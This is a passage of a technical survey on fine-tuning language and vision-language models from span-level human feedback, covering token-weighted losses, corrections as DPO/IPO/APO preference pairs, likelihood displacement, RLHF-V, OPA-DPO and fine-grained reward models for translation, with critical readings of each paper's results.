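TWA uses the ordinary loss, −log p, on the tokens before the first error. It ignores correct tokens that come later, which Zhang and colleagues call off-trajectory. For the Eiffel Tower sentence, training therefore looks like this:

| Tokens | Text | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | The Eiffel Tower was completed in | −log p for each token |
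| 7–8 | 1899 | −\|w\| log(1 − p_span) |
| 9–12 | and stands in Paris | none |

This is because the last four tokens follow a beginning that the improved model should not write. In this example, they would be just as good after "1889". But if the sentence had continued "just before the new century", an annotator might have marked only the year. Training should not reinforce that continuation, because it fits 1899 but would be false after 1889.

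The same difficulty is greater in mathematical reasoning. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that the steps after an error inherit it, so it is unclear what it would mean to call one of them correct. Its method therefore trains a model to find the first error instead of grading every step. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) also looks for the first wrong step in a failed solution, so that training can penalise the error without penalising the good steps before it.

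Other researchers who work with marked text have kept the tokens that follow an error. Berger and colleagues reward any token that matches the target text, even after several errors, and suggest that this may teach the model to recover from its mistakes. Even a well-trained model sometimes makes errors, and it may continue badly after one if it has never trained on text that follows an error. Petrushkov and colleagues found that the correct part of a translation remained useful even when they replaced all the other words with random ones. Keeping the later tokens may work better in translation than in most other tasks, because the source sentence largely determines what should come next, whatever the model has just written.

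TNT also includes the later tokens, because early tests showed that they helped keep the model close to the original. This is consistent with TWA's rule, because TNT's target for these tokens is the original model's own probabilities, so they only discourage the model from changing. In TWA, the ordinary loss would teach the model to imitate a particular continuation, which another system may have written.

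Ignoring everything after the first error discards a much larger share of a long text than of a short one. Suppose each token has a 2% chance of starting an error. A 35-token translation would then have an average of about 25 tokens before the first error, or 71% of the text. A 400-token answer would have an average of 49, or 12%. Using TWA on long answers would therefore discard most of the text that annotators had checked and found acceptable.

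The rule gives some protection against careless annotation, because errors that annotators miss after the first mark have no effect on training. Errors they miss before the first mark still count as good text.

### How well TWA worked

Zhang and colleagues tested TWA on a translation model with 602 million parameters and compared it with four other ways to use the same marked translations:

- fine-tuning on all the translations, errors included
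- fine-tuning only on translations that passed a quality filter
- DPO on pairs of better and worse translations
- a version of TWA that used feedback on whole translations instead of spans

TWA beat all four for English–German and at least matched them for Chinese–English. The comparison with filtering is useful because filtering is simple and widely used. A filter discards the good beginning of a flawed translation along with the error, so the model never learns to avoid the error. Zhang and colleagues credit TWA's results to both the targeted use of errors and the selection of good text. But when they separately tested the rule of ignoring off-trajectory tokens, it improved results for only one of the two language pairs. The argument for the rule applies equally to both pairs, so the rule's practical value is still uncertain.

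The evaluation used two automatic metrics, and no human translators compared the results. One metric was trained on the same annotations as TWA, so it may give a model higher scores for avoiding whatever those annotators disliked, even if other readers would not mind it. The other metric does not have this problem.

The source of the training text also limits what the experiment can show. Other systems had written the translations, and most were better than the model's own, so any method that imitated them could improve the model even without the marks. The comparison with plain fine-tuning shows that the marks helped further, but not how TWA would work on a model's own output. There, the model would learn little from the unmarked text, and most of the improvement would have to come from the penalties. TNT's results are more encouraging on this point. In its toxicity experiment, every method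 changed the model's other behaviour less when it trained on the model's own marked replies than when it trained on marked comments written by people.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark what they liked and disliked in a model's response and to explain why. The model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right, and consecutive versions of the response formed preference pairs.

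## Corrections as preference pairs

Every correction supplies a preference pair, with the corrected text as the preferred output and the draft as the rejected one. Nobody has to compare the two, because the editor rewrote the draft to improve it. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that such preferences are more reliable than ordinary comparisons of translations, in which one version may be more fluent and the other more accurate. Translation companies usually discard the draft once they have the corrected text, but they could keep it as training data at almost no cost.

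However, editors sometimes change text that was already right or introduce new errors, and training on the pair then rewards a matter of taste or a mistake as if it were an improvement. The original and corrected texts are also far more alike than the two texts in most preference pairs. In the Eiffel Tower example, they differ in one token out of 12.

### One changed token

For the Eiffel Tower pair, the difference in log-probability that DPO works on falls into three parts:

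| Tokens | Correction | Draft | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | The Eiffel Tower was completed in 18 | The Eiffel Tower was completed in 18 | Cancel exactly |
| 8 | 89 | 99 | Carries the signal |
| 9–12 | and stands in Paris | and stands in Paris | Nearly cancel |

The first seven tokens are the same in both versions and follow the same text, so their probabilities are equal. The last four are also the same but follow different years. DPO pushes their probabilities up after "1889" and down after "1899", but the model handles the two contexts in almost the same way, so these updates largely cancel.

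At the eighth token, both probabilities come from the same set of logits, so the difference between their logarithms is the difference between two logits. DPO pushes the logit of "89" up and that of "99" down by equal amounts, however likely either token was, and does not directly change any other logit. Suppose again that the model gives "99" a probability of 0.6, "87" 0.2 and "89" 0.1. The table shows what happens when training moves the two logits by 1 and then by 2.

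| Token | Before | Logits moved by 1 | Logits moved by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 87 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 89 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The right year ends up much more probable than the wrong ones. When the unlikelihood loss used only the marking of "99" as an error, most of the probability went to "87", another wrong year.

A single token is a narrow basis for the whole preference, however. With β = 0.1, DPO treats the correction as 90% likely to win only once training has multiplied the odds of "89" against "99" by about 3.5 billion. If the two texts differed throughout, many tokens could share that change. Berger and colleagues point out the same problem for texts with a long shared opening. They used a related method called IPO (identity preference optimisation), which replaces DPO's loss with

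( log [p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − log [p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)] − 1/(2β) )²

This loss is lowest when the gap is 1/(2β), which is 5 when β is 0.1. At that point the odds have changed only 148-fold, and training stops widening the gap.

Another option, described in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), is to treat everything before the error as part of the prompt and apply DPO only to the wrong span and its replacement. The tokens before the error cancel in the DPO loss anyway, so the only real change is that the loss no longer includes the tokens after the edit. The paper instead uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the replacement and leaves a comparison with DPO to future work.

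### When the correction becomes less likely too

If each logit were a separate parameter, DPO could only make "89" more likely. In a real model, all the logits at a position are computed from the same internal state, so a change that widens the gap between two tokens' logits also changes the other logits.

A toy model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the internal state is a single number, and each logit is that number times a fixed value: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes". Training can strengthen the model's preference for "No" over "Never" just by raising the state. Raising it by 1 changes the three logits by −2, −1 and +1. If the probabilities were 0.05 for "Never", 0.85 for "No" and 0.10 for "Yes", they become 0.01, 0.53 and 0.46. "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the DPO loss has fallen. But "No" has lost more than a third of its probability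 to "Yes".

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred text's probability. In their experiments, models had to answer with one token whether they agreed with a statement in the prompt. The researchers briefly fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. Training a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to variants such as "yes".

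Razin and colleagues found the same effect with whole answers. They had two chat models answer unsafe requests and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the label recorded only which refusal a reward model scored higher. DPO lowered the Llama 3 model's refusal rate on these requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and a smaller Gemma model's from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though compliance was never labelled better than refusal in the training data.

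To predict which pairs cause displacement, the researchers add up the model's internal states before each token of the preferred text (call the sum a) and do the same for the rejected text (b). Their score is

a · b − a · a

where the dot is the inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point the same way. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred texts lost. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after an adjustment for length, prevented the drop in refusals.

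Edit distance did not predict displacement, which is mildly reassuring for corrections. Two refusals can put the model in similar states while sharing few words, and a small edit can reverse a text's meaning. But the tests used ordinary preference data, in which even the closest pairs probably differ more than a draft and a light correction. The score itself is less reassuring, because its maximum is zero when a and b have the same magnitude, and two nearly identical texts come close to that.

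### DPO-Positive and anchored preference optimisation

DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the preferred text becomes less likely than it was before training. From the gap between the two log-ratios, it subtracts a multiple of

max( 0, log [p_ref(y_w | x) / p(y_w | x)] )

Suppose training halves the probability of the correction and cuts that of the draft to a tenth. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616. DPO-Positive adds a penalty for the drop in the correction's probability, so its loss would rise if the penalty's multiplier were above 2.3. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) objects that this penalty becomes substantial only when the preferred text's probability is close to zero, and finds that the rejected text still dominates training, as it does in DPO.

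D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, wanted developers to decide which way each text's probability should move. With r_w and r_l for β log (p / p_ref) of the preferred and rejected texts, their anchored preference optimisation (APO) has two main versions:

- APO-zero minimises −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l), which raises the preferred text and lowers the rejected one.
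- APO-down minimises σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l), which lowers both, but the rejected one further.

APO-zero suits preferred texts that are better than what the model usually writes, and APO-down suits texts that are worse, as when a developer trains a new model on answers from older, weaker models.

The two versions treat the shared words differently when the pairs are nearly identical. The table gives the token weights at the first training step, with β = 0.1.

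| Loss | Correction's tokens | Draft's tokens | Net weight on the seven opening tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| APO-zero | +0.025 | −0.025 | 0 |
| APO-down | 0 | −0.025 | −0.025 |

At this step, APO-down lowers the probability of the draft and does not raise the probability of the correction. It also makes "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 18" less likely, though those tokens are correct. Later steps keep lowering their probability, because APO-down is designed to make both texts less likely and both contain these tokens.

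D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the losses on corrections written by GPT-4 Turbo, which revised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers to 32,000 prompts while keeping most of each answer intact. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure is the best of 18 checkpoints from one training run, so all of them are somewhat inflated.

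| Training on revised answers | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the revisions only | +0.65 | +2.70 |
| DPO | +0.55 | +5.05 |
| APO-zero | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| APO-down | −1.05 | −1.20 |

APO-zero did best on both versions, beating DPO by a large margin on the first but by less than a point on the second. APO-down made the model worse, as its designers would expect when the preferred texts come from a stronger model.

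The experiment also supports using corrections rather than answers written from scratch. In another dataset, the researchers paired the Llama model's answer to each prompt with a fresh answer from GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo had written the preferred text in both datasets, yet DPO on the fresh answers lowered the two scores by 5.00 and 3.10 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that DPO uses any difference between the texts to reduce its loss, and many of the differences between the fresh answers and the Llama model's may not be relevant to quality. But the revised answers were on average 1,108 character edits away from the drafts, so these results provide little evidence about pairs that differ by a word or two.

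### RLHF-V: correcting image descriptions

Models that describe images often hallucinate, mentioning objects that are not there or getting numbers and positions wrong. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct these errors and trained a model on the pairs of original and corrected descriptions. They chose corrections over rankings because long descriptions usually have different strengths and faults, which makes it hard to say which is better. Even a clear ranking does not show what the right description would have been.

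The researchers collected about 1,400 corrected answers from Muffin, a model that combines an image encoder with a 13-billion-parameter language model. The answers averaged 64 words after correction, with 2.65 corrected segments each. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions, 17% numbers and 10% attributes such as colour.

Their method, dense DPO, gives the changed segments more weight. In the DPO formula, it replaces the log-probability of each text with a weighted average over its tokens:

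(1/N) × [ sum of log p over unchanged tokens + γ × sum of log p over changed tokens ]

Here N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of changed ones, and γ was 5. Each version of the Eiffel Tower sentence has 11 unchanged tokens and 1 changed token, so N is 16. The changed token, which is the second token of the year, has a weight of 5/16, and every other token has a weight of 1/16.

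The opening tokens cancel in plain DPO too, so the extra weight mainly makes the changed tokens count more than the tokens that follow an edit. With two or three edits in 64 words, those later tokens can make up most of a description. Dividing by N also has a side effect when an edit changes the length of the text. If the correction had three changed tokens instead of one, its N would be 26 while the draft's stayed at 16. The shared opening tokens would then have a weight of 1/26 in the preferred text and 1/16 in the rejected one, so training would slightly lower their probability.

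People checked each model's answers to 146 prompts for hallucinations, and the table gives the share of answers with at least one. Every version except the original Muffin was also fine-tuned on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images with short answers written by people.

| Training | False objects | Any hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None (Muffin) | 33.6% | 74.7% |
| VQAv2 only | 34.3% | 65.1% |
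| VQAv2 and plain DPO on the corrections | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| VQAv2 and dense DPO on the corrections | 21.9% | 55.5% |

The paper's headline 34.8% reduction in hallucination is the relative fall in false objects, from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share of answers with any hallucination fell by 26%, and half of that fall came from training on VQAv2, which used no corrections. The corrections clearly reduced false objects, which training on VQAv2 had not done. Dense DPO beat plain DPO by three answers out of 146, far too few to show that its extra weighting helps. It did better on positions and worse on numbers.

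Yu and colleagues also report that 200 corrections reduced hallucination about as much as ten times that number of ranked pairs. The rankings came from another project, so the prompts and answers differed too, not only the type of feedback. The comparison therefore shows that a small set of corrections can be very useful, but not how much of the benefit comes from showing where the errors are.

*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) sets token weights without human corrections. The method blurs the image to find which token the model would predict from the text alone. If the model still favours that token over the word in the preferred answer when given the clear image, it has probably failed to use what the image shows. The word in the preferred answer then gets extra weight if blurring the image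 also makes little difference to its score. The weights therefore depend on where the model fails to use the image, rather than on what a person changed, as in RLHF-V.

### Corrections the model would hardly ever write

Training on text from a more capable model can make a model hallucinate more. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 image descriptions by the much stronger GPT-4V. The fine-tuned model's answers mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. The model had learned to describe details it could not reliably recognize.

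A model may also learn very little from preference training on unfamiliar text. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, give two reasons. The first is the penalty for drifting from the frozen copy. The penalty for giving a text any fixed probability grows without limit as the text's probability under that copy approaches zero, and they conclude that DPO can never teach such a text. This conclusion is too strong, because language models give every text some probability and the penalty grows only logarithmically as that probability shrinks. Raising a text's probability from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 1% adds about 0.87 to the divergence that the penalty measures, before multiplication by β. That is a real penalty, but a large enough reward could outweigh it.

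Their second reason, about the size of DPO's steps, is more convincing. The steps shrink as the model learns to rank the pair correctly, and DPO ranks texts by how much their probability has grown, not by how high it is. Suppose training raises a correction's probability from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ and leaves the draft's unchanged. With β = 0.1, the correction's r_w is now 6.9, and the steps are about 500 times smaller than at the start. Training on the pair has practically stopped, though the model would still write the correction only once in ten billion attempts.

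Berger and colleagues saw a related problem in translation. They trained a multilingual language model on about 7,000 corrected English–German translations and 9,300 English–Russian ones. Other systems had written the drafts, so both texts in each pair were off-policy. The table's first column gives the share of German test pairs in which the model gave the correction a higher average log-probability per token than the draft. The other columns give scores from XCOMET, an automatic quality metric with a maximum of 100.

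| Training | Correction more likely (German) | Quality (German) | Quality (Russian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 94.3 | 85.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the corrections | 61.7% | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| IPO on the pairs | 68.3% | 95.9 | 89.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO | 69.9% | 95.9 | 95.6 |

Fine-tuning on the corrections alone made both the corrections and the drafts more likely, because the two texts are so similar. In Russian, the drafts' probability rose more than the corrections' did. With IPO, lowering the probability of the drafts also lowered that of the corrections. In German, the corrections became more likely while the drafts stayed near or below their starting probability, but only when the model was fine-tuned before IPO.

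The Russian scores show the limits of preference training most clearly. The untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the source sentence. IPO taught it to rank corrections above drafts, but it still did not translate competently, because a model can rank two texts correctly and usually write something else. The differences among the trained German models are small, and Berger and colleagues decided when to stop training using a version of the metric that produced these scores. A second metric gave similar results, but no human evaluators judged the translations.

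### Fine-tuning before DPO

Yang and colleagues used the same order for image descriptions and call their method OPA-DPO, where OPA stands for on-policy alignment. It has four steps:

1. The model answers about 4,800 prompts about images.
2. GPT-4V scores each sentence for hallucination, records whether the fault lies in reading the image or in using language, and rewrites faulty sentences with as few changes as possible.
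3. The model undergoes fine-tuning on these corrections and on reference answers.
4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also serves as the frozen copy.

After the third step, the model no longer assigns the corrections such low probability, so DPO can learn from them. The loss also gives faulty sentences more weight, as RLHF-V does for changed segments. A further term keeps the preferred answers from losing probability. Another compares the same answer paired with a clear image and with a partly masked one, so that the model learns to rely on the image.

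The researchers tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that describes images. The table shows the share of descriptions that contained a hallucination on AMBER, a benchmark of about 1,000 images.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

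Using both steps together worked much better than using either alone. On 200 heavily revised answers, DPO alone barely changed the probability of the corrected text, which is consistent with the argument about step sizes. The weights on faulty sentences and image errors mattered much less. Removing them raised the smaller model's rate from 11.6% to 12.6%.

The rates were lower partly because the trained models said less. The smaller model mentioned 47.9% of the objects in the images after training, compared with 51.6% before, and Yang and colleagues describe the trained models as slightly conservative. The corrections came from GPT-4V instead of people. A person's wording might be even less familiar to the model, which would make fine-tuning first more important, but the experiment did not test this.

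Another solution is to avoid outside text. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, object that corrected answers drift away from what the model would write. They generate new images from the model's own captions and have a judge model list what each has in common with the original. Objects that keep recurring are probably in the original image. The model receives this list as a hint and writes several descriptions, and the judge picks the best and worst as a preference pair. In their comparison, the smaller LLaVA model hallucinated in 9.6% of AMBER descriptions with this method and 13.7% with OPA-DPO. For the larger model, the figures were 9.2% and 9.4%, so OPA-DPO, which uses expert corrections and fine-tunes first, worked practically as well there.

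### Letting the model rewrite what a person marked

A model can also write the corrections after a person has marked the faults. Marking faults is quicker for the person than correcting them, and the corrected text stays close to what the model would normally write. CH-Wang and colleagues tested this in 2025 with long answers based on a document.

Researchers took Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and papers on AI, and had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about them, such as a request to design a staff training programme based on a restaurant review. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote two answers to each question. In a pilot study, three annotators marked spans they liked or disliked in 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers turned these explanations into checklists of 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one. Four new annotators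 then marked pairs of answers, ticked reasons for each mark and said which answer they preferred. The resulting dataset has 277 marked answers, with 1,303 disliked spans but only 145 liked ones.

The Llama model received each answer with the marks, the reasons and the source document. It rewrote the disliked spans one by one and could change the surrounding words if the fix required it. The researchers discarded and regenerated any sequence in which a step changed too much. Answers had an average of 4.7 disliked spans, so a typical one produced a chain of five or six versions, which gave four or five stepwise preference pairs.

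Comparing two answers took 419 seconds without marking and 455 seconds with it, only 9% longer. The researchers calculate that the marked answers yield about ten preference pairs instead of one. The difference in time is surprisingly small, because two answers contain on average about ten marked spans, each with nearly four ticked reasons, and nobody could add all that in 36 seconds. Marking must have replaced some of the thinking that a comparison requires, or other differences between the two measurements hide some of the time marking takes. The 9% figure also applies to people who compare two long answers anyway, and does not show how long it would take to mark a single answer.

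Annotators agreed moderately about which answer was better, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement on the exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that annotators were not asked to find every fault, so one person may leave out a mark that they would accept from someone else. This is plausible, but the study did not ask annotators to judge one another's marks.

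### Human and automatic ratings

The researchers trained the same Llama model on several kinds of pairs. For each kind, they tried DPO, DPO-Positive, APO-zero and APO-down and kept whichever did best on validation data. They compared the resulting models by Elo rating, in which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. Four people made 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and an automatic judge made 2,898 on 138 prompts.

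| Training | Pairs | Human Elo | Automatic Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Fine-tuning on final rewrites | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Sample of the stepwise pairs | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise pairs | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The lead of 169 points over ordinary preference pairs means people would choose the model trained on stepwise pairs about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points, or from 51% to 81% of comparisons, so the human ratings alone can't establish whether the advantage is large or trivial. The automatic judge made many more comparisons, and its interval of 207 to 291 points corresponds to 77% to 84%. The judge is a language model with its own biases, but its results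 make it unlikely that the lead is due to chance.

Stepwise pairs had no clear advantage over pairing the original answer with its final rewrite. Their lead of 22 points corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons, and the interval easily includes zero. When both methods used the same number of pairs, human judges favoured the stepwise pairs by 8 points and the automatic judge favoured the full rewrites by 15. Most of the benefit apparently came from rewriting the faults that people had marked, and splitting the rewrite into small steps added little. A developer could therefore ask for one full rewrite instead of a series of small edits.

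The comparison with ordinary pairs was not quite fair, because only the models trained on rewrites were first fine-tuned on the final versions. This fine-tuning did not raise the rating by itself, so it can hardly explain the whole lead. But OPA-DPO shows that fine-tuning can make later preference training much more effective, and the same might have happened here. The effect should be weaker, since the Llama model wrote the rewrites itself and probably did not give them a very low probability before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the ordinary-pairs model on the same rewrites would have shown whether this happened, though that model would then also have benefited from the markings.

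DPO sometimes failed completely on the stepwise pairs, and the trained model produced degenerate output. The researchers mention likelihood displacement as a known risk when the texts are so similar. Requiring one small edit to account for a large gap may also have contributed. APO-down did best on the validation data for every kind of pair made from rewrites, although it had made the model worse in the experiment by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. One possible reason is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred texts in that experiment, while here they came from the same model, which had already trained on the final rewrites. The early versions in each chain still contain marked faults, so they may well be worse than what the fine-tuned model writes, which is the situation APO-down was designed for.

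CH-Wang and colleagues did not check that each step improved the answer, and they acknowledge that an intermediate version may be worse than the one before it, for instance because its style is no longer consistent. The rewriting model also has to understand the complaint and be able to fix the problem. A model that does not know when the Eiffel Tower was finished could replace "1899" with "1887", and the resulting preference pair would favor one wrong year over another. In this study, the prompt included the source document, which made factual errors easier to fix. The researchers tested only an 8-billion-parameter model and say they do not know whether the method would improve the strongest models of the time.

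The researchers also suggest that marking a single span per answer may be enough, because training on 277 sampled steps worked almost as well as training on all 1,303. Their other results do not support this. The sampled steps came from chains that annotators had marked in full, and a model trained on only the first edit of each answer scored 95 points lower with human judges. First edits all fix the leftmost fault, so they offer less variety than steps from anywhere in the chain. Asking annotators to mark whichever fault bothers them most might avoid that problem, and the researchers list this among the cheaper procedures they would like to test.

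## Predicting error spans and using them as rewards

People don't have time to mark the thousands of new outputs that a generator writes during reinforcement learning. Developers therefore train a second model, an error detector, on texts that people have already marked. They then run it on each new output and reward or penalise each part according to what the detector finds.

Wu and colleagues established this approach for large language models in 2023 under the name Fine-Grained RLHF, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They divide an output into segments, score each segment and assign the score to its last token. With one detector for each kind of error, the reward for token t is

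r_t = (sum of w_k × R_k(j) over all detectors k with a segment j that ends at t) − β log [p(y_t | x, y_<t) / p_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

where R_k(j) is detector k's score for segment j and w_k is the weight of that kind of error. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, applied token by token.

Suppose the answer is "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899. It stands in Paris." A detector for factual errors gives −1 to a false sentence and +1 to any other, with a weight of 0.5, so the first sentence ends with a reward of −0.5 and the second with +0.5. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), credits each token with the rewards that arrive at that token or later, counting distant ones less, and subtracts what a separate value model had predicted. The penalty therefore affects every token of the first sentence and none of the second. Because it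 doesn't single out "99", PPO needs many outputs to identify those digits as the error. If the answer were a single sentence, the reward would arrive at the end, as it does with an ordinary reward model.

### The same reward, paid earlier

Wu and colleagues first tested the timing of rewards by itself. They trained GPT-2 to continue web text that tends to provoke toxic language, with continuations of up to 48 tokens. The rewards came from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier that its developers trained on millions of human judgements. In one version, the whole continuation earned 1 minus its toxicity. In the other, each sentence earned

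toxicity of the text before it − toxicity of the text including it

These differences sum to the toxicity at the start minus the toxicity at the end. Without discounting, that sum differs from the whole-output reward only by a constant, so both versions favour the same continuations and only the timing of the reward differs.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2) | 0.192 | 9.58 |
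| One reward per continuation | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity here is the worst score among four continuations, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, so a lower value suggests more fluent writing. Sentence rewards reduced toxicity by 58% and whole-output rewards by 32%, a large difference for texts of only a few sentences. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards. But Perspective supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so the experiment shows that sentence rewards are better at lowering the classifier's scores, not how toxic people would find the texts.

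### Three detectors for long answers

In the second experiment, a T5 model answered ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages, and human annotators marked its errors. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their detectors to judge whole segments, with a different length for each kind of error.

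| Error | Segment | Weight | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 0.3 | 69.6% |
| False or unsupported statement | Sentence | 0.5 | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 | 70.9% of pairs |

Annotators took about six minutes per question, whether they marked errors or compared answers. Writing an answer from scratch would have taken about 15 minutes. However, those marking errors reviewed one answer per question, while those comparing answers judged all six pairings of four answers.

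People found fewer errors of every kind in answers from the system trained with three detectors than in answers from a system trained on preferences. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. Preference training made answers more irrelevant or repetitive than they had been before. The system trained with detectors had only a small advantage in overall quality.

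The preference system was a weak baseline because its reward model predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance. The three detectors also had narrower tasks than that reward model, so this experiment isolates the benefit of locating errors less cleanly than the toxicity test does.

### Detectors that pull in different directions

Each of the two segment detectors gives +1 when it finds no error and −1 when it does. Suppose the generator copies a true but irrelevant sentence with no commas from the passages. The sentence gets 0.5 for being true and loses 0.3 for being irrelevant, for a net reward of 0.2. If it has one comma, the relevance penalty applies twice and the net reward is −0.1. Without the relevance detector, every such sentence would get 0.5.

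This arithmetic fits what happened when Wu and colleagues removed the relevance detector. Answers became 76% longer, and the generator filled them with text copied from the passages. When they removed the factual detector instead, the generator answered questions without consulting the passages and often made things up.

The detectors also competed when all three were in use. The relevance reward rose for the first 250 training steps and then declined, while the completeness reward fell at first and then recovered. Changing the weight on relevance changed the kind of answer the generator learned to write:

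| Weight on relevance | Average length | Segments judged relevant | Sentences judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% |

The detectors themselves produced the percentages. Wu and colleagues present this control as a benefit, since some users want short answers and others want thorough ones. It also requires the developer to decide how much irrelevant text is as bad as a false statement. People make this trade-off implicitly when they choose between whole answers, but not when they mark errors.

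### Paying for each token of a translation

Machine translation researchers had years of MQM error marks from professional translators. In *xCOMET*, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) used these marks to train a model that labels every token of a translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error, and gives the translation an overall score. They trained it first on about a million overall quality ratings, then on 176,000 translations with error labels, some of them artificial hallucinations. The last stage used about 25,000 translations with especially careful marks. The released versions have 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters.

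Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, used the smaller version to reward translation models during PPO. A "severity map" converts each severity label into a number, and all tokens of a word receive the same reward. If a translation wrongly dated the Eiffel Tower to 1899, and the date was split into the tokens "18" and "99", both tokens would receive the reward for the error, instead of the end of the sentence.

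The choice of numbers mattered a great deal. Ramos and colleagues compared five maps on English–French translation, after ordinary fine-tuning had brought the model to 86.01 on COMET-22, an automatic quality metric.

| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM penalties | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| MQM reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
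| Gradual rewards | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Gradual penalties | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

Only the map with gradual rewards gave better results than fine-tuning, and it assigns a positive reward of 1 even to a critical error. Training still discourages the error because PPO compares each reward with the expected one, and 1 is well below the expected reward when most tokens get 8.

Ramos and colleagues attribute the winning map's success to the gradual steps between its rewards. But the map of gradual penalties has steps of the same sizes in reverse order, and it did slightly worse than fine-tuning alone. The effect on length may also help explain the result. Under the MQM penalties, an empty translation and a perfect one both score 0, so leaving out a phrase that the model would get wrong improves the total. Under the gradual penalties, even correct words lower the total by 1 each. The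 winning map discourages omissions, because dropping a token loses up to 8, but it also rewards padding. Two superfluous tokens with minor errors add 8 to the total. Ramos and colleagues say that clipping, which limits the size of PPO's updates, reduces the bias towards long outputs.

The results also leave some doubt about how much the location of errors contributed. The model reached 86.08 with a single MQM-style score per translation, computed from the same detector's spans, and 85.97 with token rewards that used MQM penalties. Token rewards had an advantage only with the gradual map, so some of that advantage may come from the map's reward values rather than from knowing where the errors are. Testing a whole-translation reward computed with the gradual map would help settle this.

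Token rewards from xCOMET raised BLEU in both directions between English and French but lowered chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters, by about seven points. There was no such drop in English–German. This side effect is hard to explain, but Ramos and colleagues suggest that training favoured token-level features over character-level accuracy.

### What the translators thought

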